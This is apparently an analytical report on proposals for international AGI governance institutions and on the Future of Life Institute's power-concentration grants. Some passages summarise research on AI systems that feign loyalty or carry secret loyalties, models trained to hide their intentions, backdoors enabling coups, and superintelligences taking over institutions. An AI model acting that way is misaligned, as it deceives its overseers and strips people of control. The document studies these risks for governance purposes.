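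*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes four institutions, all based on controlling *compute*, the computing power used to train AI. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions. OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4. Belfield's system starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about five times as many.

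National regulation comes first, and would require a company to notify its government before a training run above the threshold. Later, the company might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, as companies do before launching a rocket. It would also have to protect the trained model from theft, report how it uses its data centers and let outside experts test the model before release.

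An International AI Agency would then develop common standards, monitor whether countries follow them and help spread the benefits. Belfield copied this dual mandate from the IAEA, which promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use. His next institution, a Secure Chips Agreement inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to join. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

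In the finished paper, the fourth institution replaced the "CERN for AI." The United States, its allies and private companies would train the most powerful models in a joint project. Belfield argues that this would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one technology company or one country. But this comparison doesn't show that an alliance is better than the international laboratory he first had in mind. A laboratory on the CERN model could have admitted China from the start, whereas Belfield leaves "agreements with adversaries" to the last of the alliance's five phases.

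Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* provides some of the missing comparison between a project led by the United Nations and one led by a smaller coalition. The coalition would be more feasible, need fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and be less likely to get stuck in the Security Council. It would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or even a conflict. FLI wanted to prevent such a race, so Belfield's change made the project easier to start but sacrificed much of its purpose.

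### Villalobos and Maas: from a ban to a framework

Villalobos changed direction even more. He had planned to compare existing bans on dangerous technologies, identify where they would fail for AGI, and recommend terms for a treaty prohibiting misaligned AGI, meaning AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Instead, he and Matthijs Maas, a colleague at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote a chapter, *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), in favor of a framework convention on AI, which is a much broader kind of treaty.

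Under a framework convention, countries first agree on goals and general duties, and set up regular meetings and a secretariat. They later negotiate *protocols*, which are separate agreements with precise rules. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, for example, governments promised to protect the ozone layer, and they later agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut particular chemicals. A country can join the convention before it knows or accepts everything that later protocols will require.

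Villalobos and Maas see this as a way to prevent a split. Without a common treaty, the United States and its allies might agree on mild safety rules that preserve their lead, while China and Global South countries create a rival regime to demand stricter rules and a share of the benefits. A framework could include vague versions of both sides' aims. It would also postpone detailed rules until governments know more about AI, which matters because treaties are very hard to change.

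The drawback is that later agreements can take years to follow. The 1992 climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The Montreal Protocol was unusual in taking effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. Some governments also treat a vague minimum duty as the most they need to do. Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can accept such delays with AI, so they recommend a hybrid of precise, binding rules on whatever countries already agree about and protocols for everything else.

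Villalobos's original ban could fit into this system, because the chapter lists prohibitions on unacceptable types of AI among the things a convention might cover. But the hybrid puts off disputed questions, and whether to forbid AGI is among the most disputed. The framework wouldn't be needed to win over countries that already agreed to a ban, and those opposed could join it while refusing the protocol.

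### Bullock and Christoph: one AGI under a global body

Bullock's agency began as a partnership between governments and companies. The Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) describes a coalition led by the United States, the European Union and China and based jointly at the United Nations and the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. Governments would subsidize companies' projects, evaluate their models and develop uses for the public good as well as profitable ones.

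The proposal referred to projects in the plural, but Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, considers a world with a single AGI and spends part of the report on how to build it. He prefers an "open agency" to a unitary agent, which is one system that makes plans and carries them out. In an open agency, some components suggest plans, others look for flaws, and people choose among the options, so people have more chances to notice a problem and intervene.

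This connects the institution to the 2015 category of control, because the AI's structure determines what its overseers can see and stop. It also makes Bullock's plan depend on an unproven design. He lists ten challenges, including resistance from companies, weak democratic accountability and the centralization of power that a single AGI would bring.

Christoph stayed closest to his proposal. His paper, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (2024), describes a UN organization that would ban unauthorized AGI development, run an international project and distribute the results. He expects the organization to take five to seven years to become fully operational.

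He also gives the most specific answer to FLI's question about Vanuatu and Japan. He would give countries with advanced AI 100 votes each, plus more for technological contributions. A middle group would get 50 each, plus more for population, and the rest would get 25 each. Companies and civil society would share 200 votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the total.

If all 193 UN members joined, with five in the top group, 40 in the middle and 148 at the bottom, the groups would have 500, 2,000 and 3,700 votes before any additional votes, out of 6,400 including companies and civil society. The countries with the least AI would hold 58 percent and the five AI powers 8 percent. To block a major decision on their own, the five would need about 490 additional votes each, nearly five times their basic allotment. The bonus for technological contributions therefore matters far more than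 the basic numbers, and countries would probably fight hardest over how to calculate it.

Another rule limits any member or coalition to 40 percent of the votes. This limit makes sense only for formal alliances, because if it applied to any group of countries voting the same way, no vote could reach the required two-thirds. Countries could avoid the limit by cooperating informally.

Christoph's technical definition of AGI is also much too broad. One of his thresholds is a training run of 1,000 petaflop-days (about 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations). By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 required more than 200 times that. A ban on unauthorized AGI would therefore cover many systems that fall far short of FLI's definition.

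### A secret training run under two of the designs

Imagine a country with 200,000 advanced chips in registered data centers. Its government secretly uses 50,000 of them for a training run of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, twice Belfield's threshold, and reports those chips as idle. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the run takes

2 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (50,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

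or about 116 days.

Under Belfield's system, the government should have notified its own regulator, but the regulator answers to the government that is cheating, so the international agency would have to discover the run itself. One method he describes is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with something else can't solve its puzzle in time, so the test shows that the chip is in use, but not what it is doing. A quarter of the country's chips are falsely listed as idle, so if auditors test 20 at random, the chance of missing every false entry is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3 percent.

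A more careful government would report that the chips were running weather forecasts. The puzzles would then reveal nothing suspicious, so inspectors would need to visit the data center and compare its records with the usage reports. If the government moved the chips to a hidden building, a registry with a unique number for each chip could show that they were missing, as long as auditors checked the original location.

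Once the agency had proof, it could withdraw the country's certificate, and exporters would stop selling chips to that country. This would make the next run harder but wouldn't stop the current one, because the government already has the chips it needs. The penalty would also have little effect on a country that makes good enough chips at home.

The organization Christoph proposes would get its first sign of the secret run from a worldwide registry that tracks the sale and use of powerful hardware in real time. The run would pass his threshold in 72 minutes. Software would flag the unusual activity for staff to investigate, and inspectors could then visit. Inspectors would visit high-risk facilities every quarter, so a 116-day run there would overlap with at least one regular inspection. They would visit other facilities once a year, with about a one-in-three chance of arriving during the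 run. Christoph also wants 30 percent of inspections to be unannounced.

Unauthorized AGI development is the most serious of his three classes of violation. The organization would cut off the offender's access to computing power, impose fines and possibly seek criminal charges, and it would lift the restrictions only after 24 months of full compliance. But member states enforce the organization's rules on their own territory, and in this case the offender is the state itself. The case would next go to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorize force.

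The United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a decision. Christoph kept vetoes out of his organization's council so it could act quickly, but his plan for dealing with states that disobey depends on a body that has them. Both designs could work against a company or a small country that imports its chips, but they are much weaker against the United States and China, the two countries most likely to build AGI first.

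### Verification, sovereignty and consent

The best-known objection to an IAEA for AI is that software can't be controlled like uranium. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that AI is intangible, widely used and hard to contain, especially when developers release it openly. Belfield replies that training a leading model is a huge industrial undertaking. He estimates that by 2030 the largest runs could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Only one to three companies carry out each of several stages of chip production, fewer than make the equipment that nuclear exporters control. The law and security publication Lawfare also treats IAEA inspections as a possible model for AI.

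Belfield is right about training, but Chatham House's point still applies once a model has been trained. Enriched uranium is hard to make and move, whereas anyone can copy a finished model onto ordinary storage drives. An agency that monitors training may know who made a dangerous model but have no way to retrieve it once someone has stolen or published it.

Better algorithms cause another problem because they could reduce developers' need for concentrated computing power, which Belfield concedes would make his plan much less attractive. If efficiency tripled every year, developers could match a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations with about 10<sup>24</sup> in four years. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more companies and universities. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems.

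Critics also told Belfield that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when the IAEA began in 1957. He answers that the major powers already see advanced AI as a security concern and that tests of new models will give them better evidence. That evidence may not lead them to cooperate, because two governments that agree AI is a powerful weapon could each conclude that they need to develop it first.

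Others call the IAEA itself a failure, while Belfield cites assessments that it has been remarkably successful. North Korea's case partly supports both views. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium in 1992, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Monitoring worked well enough to give other countries 14 years' warning, but they failed to use it.

Inspections require countries to give up some sovereignty and expose commercial and military secrets. Belfield would start with remote checks and pilot projects and add visits later. He points out that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power plants, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. Christoph would offer large countries influence and small ones a guaranteed share of the benefits. Villalobos and Maas would make joining easy by asking little of members at first.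 Gradual commitment is a sensible way to win members, but each of these plans postpones the demand that a great power is most likely to refuse.

Before the application deadline, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, judged that the search for a single institution had faded because AI raised too many different problems for too many different actors. FLI has also sought ways to win great-power consent by offering doctoral fellowships on US-China AI governance. Designing a treaty in Cambridge or Florence can't replace knowledge of the two governments, which may help a researcher find an agreement both would accept.

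### The designs and the arrangements of 2026

The form that Villalobos and Maas recommend already exists on a smaller scale. The Council of Europe, a European organization separate from the European Union, adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Berlin think tank GPPi considers it an imperfect but solid step from voluntary principles toward binding rules. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the European Commission and the United States as the dominant parties in the negotiations.

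The convention does very little of what FLI's applicants proposed. It sets no limit on training runs and creates no inspectors. It also excludes national defense, so it might not apply to the secret run in the example. Villalobos and Maas wanted membership to be as close to universal as possible, but a regional body produced this convention, and China took no part in drafting it.

Other arrangements resemble the early stages of Belfield's plan. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, other countries copied it, and the institutes formed an international network. Governments have also held a series of AI summits, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Belfield expected such testing and meetings to lead to international monitoring and data center inspections, but no international agency does either. Regulation has also been uneven. The European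 Union passed binding rules for the most advanced models, while President Trump revoked the executive order behind the American reporting requirement in January 2025.

The Secure Chips Agreement also remains a proposal. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but it decides who may buy them based on its own interests. A country can't earn access by passing an international safety inspection, so the controls lack the incentive that Belfield's whole system depends on.

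In 2026 Astralis Foundation launched *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic Ventures. It offers about $10 million, more than 100 times what FLI spent on its six designs. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications close on October 23. The foundation expects the United States or China to build the first AI capable of automating AI research, but it thinks countries such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea can still influence how that happens. They produce essential parts of the chip supply chain, and they could act as neutral parties to test models or check compliance with an agreement.

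The call's advisers include Bengio, whose network of laboratories Tan set out to make practical, and Robert Trager. Trager led work on certifying countries' AI rules, and Belfield considers that approach the closest alternative to the agency he proposes. Astralis asks for less than FLI did in 2024, since applicants don't have to describe a stable world with AGI. The Dutch or Japanese government could act on such research without waiting for a treaty between the United States and China, although it would still need their consent to inspect anything in either country.

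## June 2024: The case against AI-driven power concentration

Four months after asking for designs of global institutions, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a call titled *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It addressed the risk that AI might concentrate power in so few hands that nobody else could take it back, which a strong institution could make worse. FLI offered $1 million to $4 million in total and anticipated grants of $100,000 to $500,000 for projects lasting up to three years, compared with $15,000 for each of the February papers. Universities and other nonprofits could apply, and they could spend the money on research, a working tool, a coalition or an organization's running costs.

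Emilia Javorsky, who runs the Futures Program, explained the reasoning behind the call in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*. She said that people who discuss AI's risks had treated power as a side issue, and she hoped the call would attract people from neighboring fields who had never thought of working on it.

### From concentrated power to permanent power

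FLI described three forms of power: control of a decisive share of the world's money, labor or materials; control of what people see and hear, including the algorithms that select it; and political authority. Powerful people in the past usually had some combination of these. Javorsky treats labor as a separate form because AI changes it so much. Companies have always needed workers, who can quit or strike. If machines can do the work, whoever owns the machines also controls the workforce.

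FLI believes AI development is pushing all of this power toward the same few owners. Javorsky limited the claim to the largest general-purpose systems, which only a handful of companies build, and said other kinds of AI could spread power more widely. A company that earns a fortune from such a system can spend it on lobbying for favorable rules, and its assistants and news feeds can influence what voters think of those rules. She thought this could happen without AGI, and that the systems of 2024 had already put most people on the way to losing their say over the future.

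FLI imagined three bad outcomes. In the first, a government could use AI to watch its population and manipulate public debate until democracy collapsed. In the second, a few companies could become more powerful than elected governments, with whole industries depending on them. In the third, superintelligent systems could take over existing institutions and pursue their own objectives with no human in charge, possibly causing human extinction. Javorsky also described a combination of tyranny and monopoly, in which a private company runs a cross-border surveillance system.

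The last step in the argument is that tyranny and monopoly would be permanent. FLI wrote, "There would be no going back." Workers whom nobody needs can't strike, and people under constant surveillance struggle to organize. Javorsky considered the problem so urgent because she concluded that the public had more leverage then than it would ever have again.

FLI gave most of these steps only a sentence or two, and permanence needs the most support, since both monopolies and dictatorships have fallen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on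 an unprecedented scale or shaping regulations in its favor. But patents expire and later governments can rewrite regulations, so these methods explain a long advantage better than a permanent one. The stronger case for permanence rests on AI replacing soldiers and workers.

### Tyranny, monopoly and loss of control

Loss of control differs from tyranny and monopoly in that it leaves machines in charge rather than people. Treating all three as one problem still has some advantages. For someone with no influence, it may matter little whether a general, a chief executive or a program gives the orders. A race among companies makes all three outcomes more likely, and one can lead to another. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a leader could seize a country with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, then lose power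 to those systems.

However, the two dangers under the shared heading differ in a way that matters for research, because a tyrant's AI obeys its operator. Better methods for making AI follow its operator's wishes would reduce the risk of losing control, but they would also help the tyrant. Only loss of control falls under the technical categories of 2015.

The remedies can also conflict. Giving many groups a powerful model weakens a monopoly but creates more places where someone could lose control of it. Keeping the model in one guarded facility does the reverse. A proposal to "reduce power concentration" could therefore reduce one of the dangers FLI describes and increase another.

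FLI also gave two different accounts of a future run by machines. In the introduction to the call, it warns of "rampant decision automation" that takes away people's agency, while in the longer explanation it describes superintelligences that "rapidly take over existing systems." Only the first account, which is more gradual, would cover, for example, a bank that lets software approve its loans and then dismisses the employees who could check them. Nobody seizes power in this case, and the software does what the bank wants. Off-switches and other measures against a sudden takeover would not solve this problem because the bank would have no reason to use them.

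### What FLI wanted to fund

The call suggested 13 topics, which offer different answers to the question of who should hold power instead.

*Public AI* means AI systems developed outside the usual corporate structure, with more public control. FLI asked how this could work and which approach would be best. Javorsky imagined a collective of citizens building such a system, or a government running a national project like the Manhattan Project. Public ownership would reduce companies' power, but a government that owned the best AI would have a better tool for surveillance. The system's designers would have to decide who could refuse the government's orders.

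*Loyal assistants* would give individuals a counterweight to companies. Javorsky wanted them to have a fiduciary duty, the obligation a trustee has to put a client's interests first. If someone asks an assistant supplied by a phone company for the best phone contract, the company has a reason to make it leave out a competitor's offer, and the user can't tell. Javorsky thought independent developers would have to build loyal assistants, although she admitted the economics were difficult.

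*Safe decentralization* would spread the governance of AI without spreading dangerous systems. For instance, a company could keep a model on secure servers while a board with members from several countries decided who could use it and for what purposes.

*Redistribution* concerns income, but FLI also asked how people would keep their agency if their labor had no value. One option is a windfall clause, in which a company promises to share its profits with the world if they reach a certain fraction of economic output. FLI's Windfall Trust project is exploring a global safety net that could distribute such money, and in July 2024 FLI held a workshop on it with the Simon Institute. Javorsky said nobody had settled who would pay out the money or how to find every recipient. She wanted binding commitments before any company became that rich, because she doubted people with such power would give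 it up voluntarily. The call also invited proposals for rewarding companies that share benefits instead of maximizing profit.

*Preference aggregation* means finding out what the public wants by methods other than traditional voting. A citizens' assembly on police cameras, for example, might find that residents accept cameras but reject face recognition, which a yes-or-no referendum would not show. Officials could ignore the result, as with the Global Deliberation Coordinator. FLI also asked for *legal remedies* against abuses by AI companies. Javorsky favored strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless.

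Two other topics were about growth. Javorsky had seen many prototypes of decentralized technology but few that reached large numbers of people, partly because their creators lacked a company's marketing staff and budget.

### What FLI did not want to fund

FLI discouraged applicants who dismissed AI's rapid progress, the need for safety or technical facts such as how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. It also discouraged projects that were not about AI and projects that only did more of what governments already do against concentration. Discouraging the latter is somewhat inconsistent with FLI's other statements. Javorsky named antitrust law among the useful tools, and *AI's Role in Reshaping Power Distribution*, an FLI project page written after the call closed, recommends promoting market competition. Applicants could presumably still propose a new way to apply antitrust law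 to AI.

The call also excluded projects that equate "democratization" with making an AI capability widely available. Millions of people can use a chatbot while one company alone decides what it will discuss, how much it costs and when to withdraw it.

FLI also ruled out projects likely to transfer power to AI systems, even decentralized ones. If a million independent AI agents owned most property and traded with one another, people would have lost control even though no single company had gained it. This rule is harder to apply to the loyal assistants on FLI's list. An assistant that compares phone contracts leaves the decision to its user. If it also manages her savings, votes her shares and negotiates with her landlord faster than she can follow, it has taken over many of her decisions, however loyal it is. A sensible test would be whether she can understand, overrule and dismiss it.

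### Does open release disperse power?

Supporters of open AI models see them as the obvious remedy for power concentration. They usually mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. A small company can adapt a model for a language that larger companies ignore, and academics can study its inner workings. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Javorsky acknowledged many of these benefits, including for safety research, and said models should be as open as they safely can be.

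FLI nevertheless called open source "insufficient," partly because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, by Javorsky's estimate, so small groups can modify a published model but can't train its successor. FLI also observed that companies with the most resources often benefit most from open projects. And technology companies had become extremely powerful even though open-source alternatives existed for most of their core products.

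The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because although open software did not prevent concentration, the industry might have become even more concentrated without it. FLI seems to have recognized this gap in the evidence, since one of its 13 topics was when open source had reduced concentration and when it had increased it.

Javorsky also questioned companies' motives, using Meta as her main example because it was then the most prominent company releasing its models. She attributed the releases to a strategy called "commoditizing the complement." A carmaker, for example, benefits when gasoline gets cheaper because cars become more attractive. Meta earns its money from products such as Facebook and Instagram, which cheap AI could improve. Free models also hurt competitors that sell AI, and outside developers do research that Meta can use. Javorsky called presenting openness as the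 solution "power washing." But a model that Meta publishes to hurt a competitor still helps the university that downloads it, so her argument is more a reason to distrust the publicity about openness than to distrust the model.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) challenges open-data advocates' view that making private information public reduces concentration. A local newspaper and a large AI company can both download the same public archive, but only the company can afford to train a leading model on it. The paper proposes that the people who produce information bargain as a group.

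An open model also disperses less power the further it lags behind the best private one. Suppose the lag is six months and the best model's *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows tenfold every year. The private model is then ahead by a factor of 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3. If AI begins to automate AI research and growth speeds up to tenfold every month, the same lag puts the private model ahead by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup>, or one million.

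Outsiders may not know how large the gap is, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could use these internal models to develop advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis without the democratic checks that apply to a state.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests a rule that would directly limit the gap between the leading developer and its competitors. The leader would have to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Competitors could then stay within a factor of ten of the leader's effective compute, however fast the field moved. Because only a few developers could buy the weights, criminals would be less likely to get a dangerous model than if the weights were public. The rule would work only if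 the government could still force the leading company to comply.

FLI was therefore right that open release is insufficient, although it does disperse some power, as defenders of open release argue. It gives people an alternative to a company's products but no way to catch up with the company. It also becomes riskier as models become more capable, because nobody can recall a published model and users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

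### How a small group could keep power

The coup report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar supplies much of the reasoning about permanence that FLI left out. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse. The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, and can also control robots. It identifies three ways in which such AI would make a coup easier:

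- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president could insist that military robots obey the commander in chief, without a clear rule for what they should do if an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's chief executive could tell AI researchers to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass it on to the next, until the army bought one.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use superhuman strategy or hacking before anyone else had comparable systems for defense.

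A leader would not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the military stayed out. Afterward, the new ruler could replace even his own supporters with machines, so strikes would accomplish little and no officer could change sides.

Forethought recommends sharing different capabilities with different groups. The public could use most strategic tools, while people who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. Employees and independent auditors would share access to AI that conducts AI research, so that no executive could secretly insert a loyalty that others couldn't detect. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, and armies would buy it from more than one developer. This is a more precise version of FLI's safe decentralization because it addresses who should have each capability instead of whether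 AI as a whole should be open.

The evidence for coup risk is still mostly theoretical. Researchers have trained models to hide their intentions. According to the report, however, this deception is basic and easy to discover, and a coup would require capabilities far beyond those of April 2025. The report therefore supports FLI's fear of permanent rule by a small group, but not Javorsky's claim that mass disempowerment doesn't require AGI.

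### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how FLI's machine-run future could arrive slowly. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US economic output pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Governments need people to pay taxes, join the army and follow the law. If AI does the work and produces most of the tax revenue, these institutions can neglect people without harming themselves.

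This can happen without any AI system or group of people planning it. A company replaces employees because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because a rival might do it first. As companies become richer, they can influence laws and culture in favor of further automation. People as a whole may lose influence even if each AI system does what its owner wants.

This is a problem for FLI's solution, because dispersing power among organizations does not necessarily return it to people. Splitting one giant company into a hundred would end a monopoly, but the hundred companies would still compete to replace their workers, perhaps more fiercely than before.

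Redistribution has a similar weakness. When a woman pays $10,000 a year in taxes, the government has some reason to help her earn more. If AI takes her job and the government pays her $20,000 a year from taxes on AI companies, she may live comfortably, but she now depends on a government that no longer needs her taxes. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that solving the economic problem through the state makes people more dependent on its goodwill.

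The paper supports its argument with the example of *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and often pay less attention to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway found oil and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, so the outcome may depend on the institutions a country has before the revenue arrives. The paper does not measure disempowerment, but it proposes several ways to do so, including AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

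The paper's proposed remedies, which overlap with FLI's topics, include better democratic processes and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest required human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect such limits to delay the process at best, because a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Even direct democracy might not help if AI had already changed what voters wanted.

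### One AGI project or many

FLI's concern about concentration is hard to reconcile with its February call, in which it accepted designs for a world with a single AGI project. Bullock and Christoph both proposed such a project, which would hold more power than any company FLI warned about in June.

FLI could reply that it asked applicants to justify a single project and did not endorse one. It could also distinguish between the number of projects and the number of people who control them. A company with one owner and a global institution with 193 member states might run the same AGI, but the institution would need far wider agreement to use it. The second defense works only if the member states can stop the people who operate the system daily.

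Forethought has studied a closely related question, whether the United States and its allies should combine their AGI projects into one. It is very uncertain, but its best guess is that combining them would probably do more harm than good because of power concentration. A company with competitors has to offer good products at reasonable prices or lose customers. A single project might promise the same, but it would not go out of business if it broke the promise. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

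According to the coup report, if one project is far ahead, there is also no outsider who knows enough to check its systems for secret loyalties. The project could use its own AI to check, but that AI might share the loyalty. Rival projects of similar ability could monitor each other's systems, and if the army used systems from several projects, a flaw in one would not affect every weapon.

Others have applied the same reasoning to a national race for superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a system powerful enough to defeat other countries would also upset the balance of power at home, so liberal democracy would probably not survive an American victory. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), whoever gains control of the system could carry out a "snap coup," perhaps through a backdoor inserted by an engineer. Javorsky's national project has the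 same problem, since public money and high safety standards would not stop an official with access to the system from misusing it.

The Western case differs somewhat from the global one that FLI considered. Forethought worried that combining Western projects would cause China to speed up and try harder to steal the technology. Including China in the project would largely remove that reason to race, but it would also leave no independent developer capable of checking the project's work.

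Several designs are meant to limit what a central project could do. In one, the project would train and test the basic model, then give private companies access to adapt it and compete for customers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes another design, based on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would make everyday decisions, while other countries would have real influence over a few important ones. The series also considers restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research by AI, and leaving helpful ones such as forecasting outside the project. Its author isn't sure this is technically possible.

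The authors think these arrangements matter because the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. They would prefer a coalition of democracies that has explicitly temporary rules, shares the benefits with other countries and reassures them about their sovereignty. The Intelsat design leaves most control with the United States, so it does less to disperse power than an institution in which every member has an equal say.

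### Is concentration safer than proliferation?

Some supporters of a single project accept that it would concentrate power but fear the alternative more. Every additional AGI project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. If each project has an independent 2 percent chance of doing so, the risk from one project is 2 percent and the risk from five is

1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> = 9.6 percent.

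If a permanent dictatorship would be just as bad as losing control, a single project would be the better choice as long as it raised the risk of dictatorship by less than 7.6 percentage points. The real numbers are unknown, and the projects would not be independent. Additional projects are less dangerous than the formula implies if developers copy each other's methods, because they may then all fail or all succeed, but more dangerous if competitors neglect safety to win a race. A single project might also be slower and more bureaucratic, which its supporters consider an advantage because it would allow more time for safety research.

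Forethought prefers several projects partly because its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and they note that a higher estimate could change their answer. They also assume that governments can regulate a race among Western companies and help several projects protect their models from theft. Someone who doubts this has a good reason to prefer a single project, despite its risk of tyranny.

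Others may doubt that AI development will become so concentrated. Rising costs reduce the number of companies that can compete, but not necessarily to one. If AGI costs $100 billion to develop and brings in $250 billion, two companies could each develop it, split the revenue and make a $25 billion profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. This is a fair objection to the idea that a single winner is inevitable, and Forethought makes it too. It is weaker against FLI's argument, because two or three companies would be enough to create the monopoly power that FLI described, and their executives could still have exclusive access to the best systems.

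## 2025 to 2026: The thirteen power concentration grants and their results

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 13 projects from its power concentration call and published pages about the awards in July 2025. FLI wanted both to fund good ideas and to find out who was already working on the problem. The winners range from newsrooms to an organization with a single researcher. In late 2026, FLI still described only the grantees' plans and listed no finished work, although it had posted papers from most of the projects in its two February 2024 calls. Grantees may have published results elsewhere.

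### Thirteen grants and a $4 million limit

An archived list of the awards adds up to about $5.64 million, although FLI had offered at most $4 million. Much of the difference comes from one grant of $1,661,750 to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for using data without copying it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* (2025). That grant is 29 percent of the total and more than three times the $500,000 FLI had expected as the upper end for one project.

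The other 12 grants total about $3.98 million, almost exactly the advertised budget. FLI may therefore have funded OpenMined on top of the program's budget, but it has not said so, and the match could be a coincidence. The call allowed for a larger total because FLI wrote that the amount would depend on the quality of the applications. FLI also planned to pay multi-year projects one year at a time, after a short progress report, so the $5.64 million may include money that grantees have not yet received.

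The ten recipients marked with a dash below share about $3.65 million, an average of $365,000 each.

| Recipient | Amount | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | – | Articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and the military |
| CalMatters | – | Investigations and data on who controls AI, with The Markup |
| Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative | – | Probably an index of how AI helps governments concentrate power |
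| Center for AI Safety | – | A call for research on safeguards that users can't easily remove |
| Center for Collective Intelligence Design | – | No description |
| Collective Intelligence Project | – | No description |
| Convergence Analysis | – | No description |
| Formation Research | $80,300 | Forecasts and tests of lock-in risk |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $242,981 | A framework for antitrust cases that involve national security |
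| Mila | – | Simulations of manipulated public debate |
| OpenMined | $1,661,750 | A system that pays data owners for each query |
| Peace Research and Education Program | – | Possibly a review of AI-enabled mass surveillance |
| Project Libertas | – | Possibly the same review of mass surveillance |

FLI's program page describes nine projects but doesn't name the grantees for two of them, an index and a surveillance review. The descriptions seem to be in alphabetical order by grantee. The index comes between CalMatters and the Center for AI Safety, which suggests that it belongs to the Cambridge group. The surveillance review comes after OpenMined, so either of the last two organizations could be responsible for it.

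The available sources describe the other three recipients but not these grants. The Center for Collective Intelligence Design is part of the British foundation Nesta. RUSI's *Kathy Peach*, a profile of the center's director, describes the center's work as combining human and machine intelligence to solve social problems. The Collective Intelligence Project had already received $150,000 for "alignment assemblies" on AI governance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023). Convergence Analysis held a two-day conference in Boston in October 2024, where 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters discussed AI's possible economic effects by 2030. The Future of Life Institute lists the conference among its Futures activities but does not connect it to the grant.

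Five of the nine described projects mainly investigate or measure concentration. None of the nine would build a public AI system or an assistant loyal to its user, although these were the first two ideas on FLI's list of topics. Either FLI received more proposals to study the problem than to create alternatives to the companies that cause it, or it judged the studies to be better proposals.

### Investigations, an index and another call

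The newsroom grants pay for reporting on power that already exists. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization in California, planned to add AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying to its Digital Democracy tools. A reporter could then see, for example, that a company had lobbied against a safety bill and given money to three members of the committee that later dropped it. The reporter would know whom to question, but the records would not prove that the money changed any votes, since the company may have supported legislators who already agreed with it.

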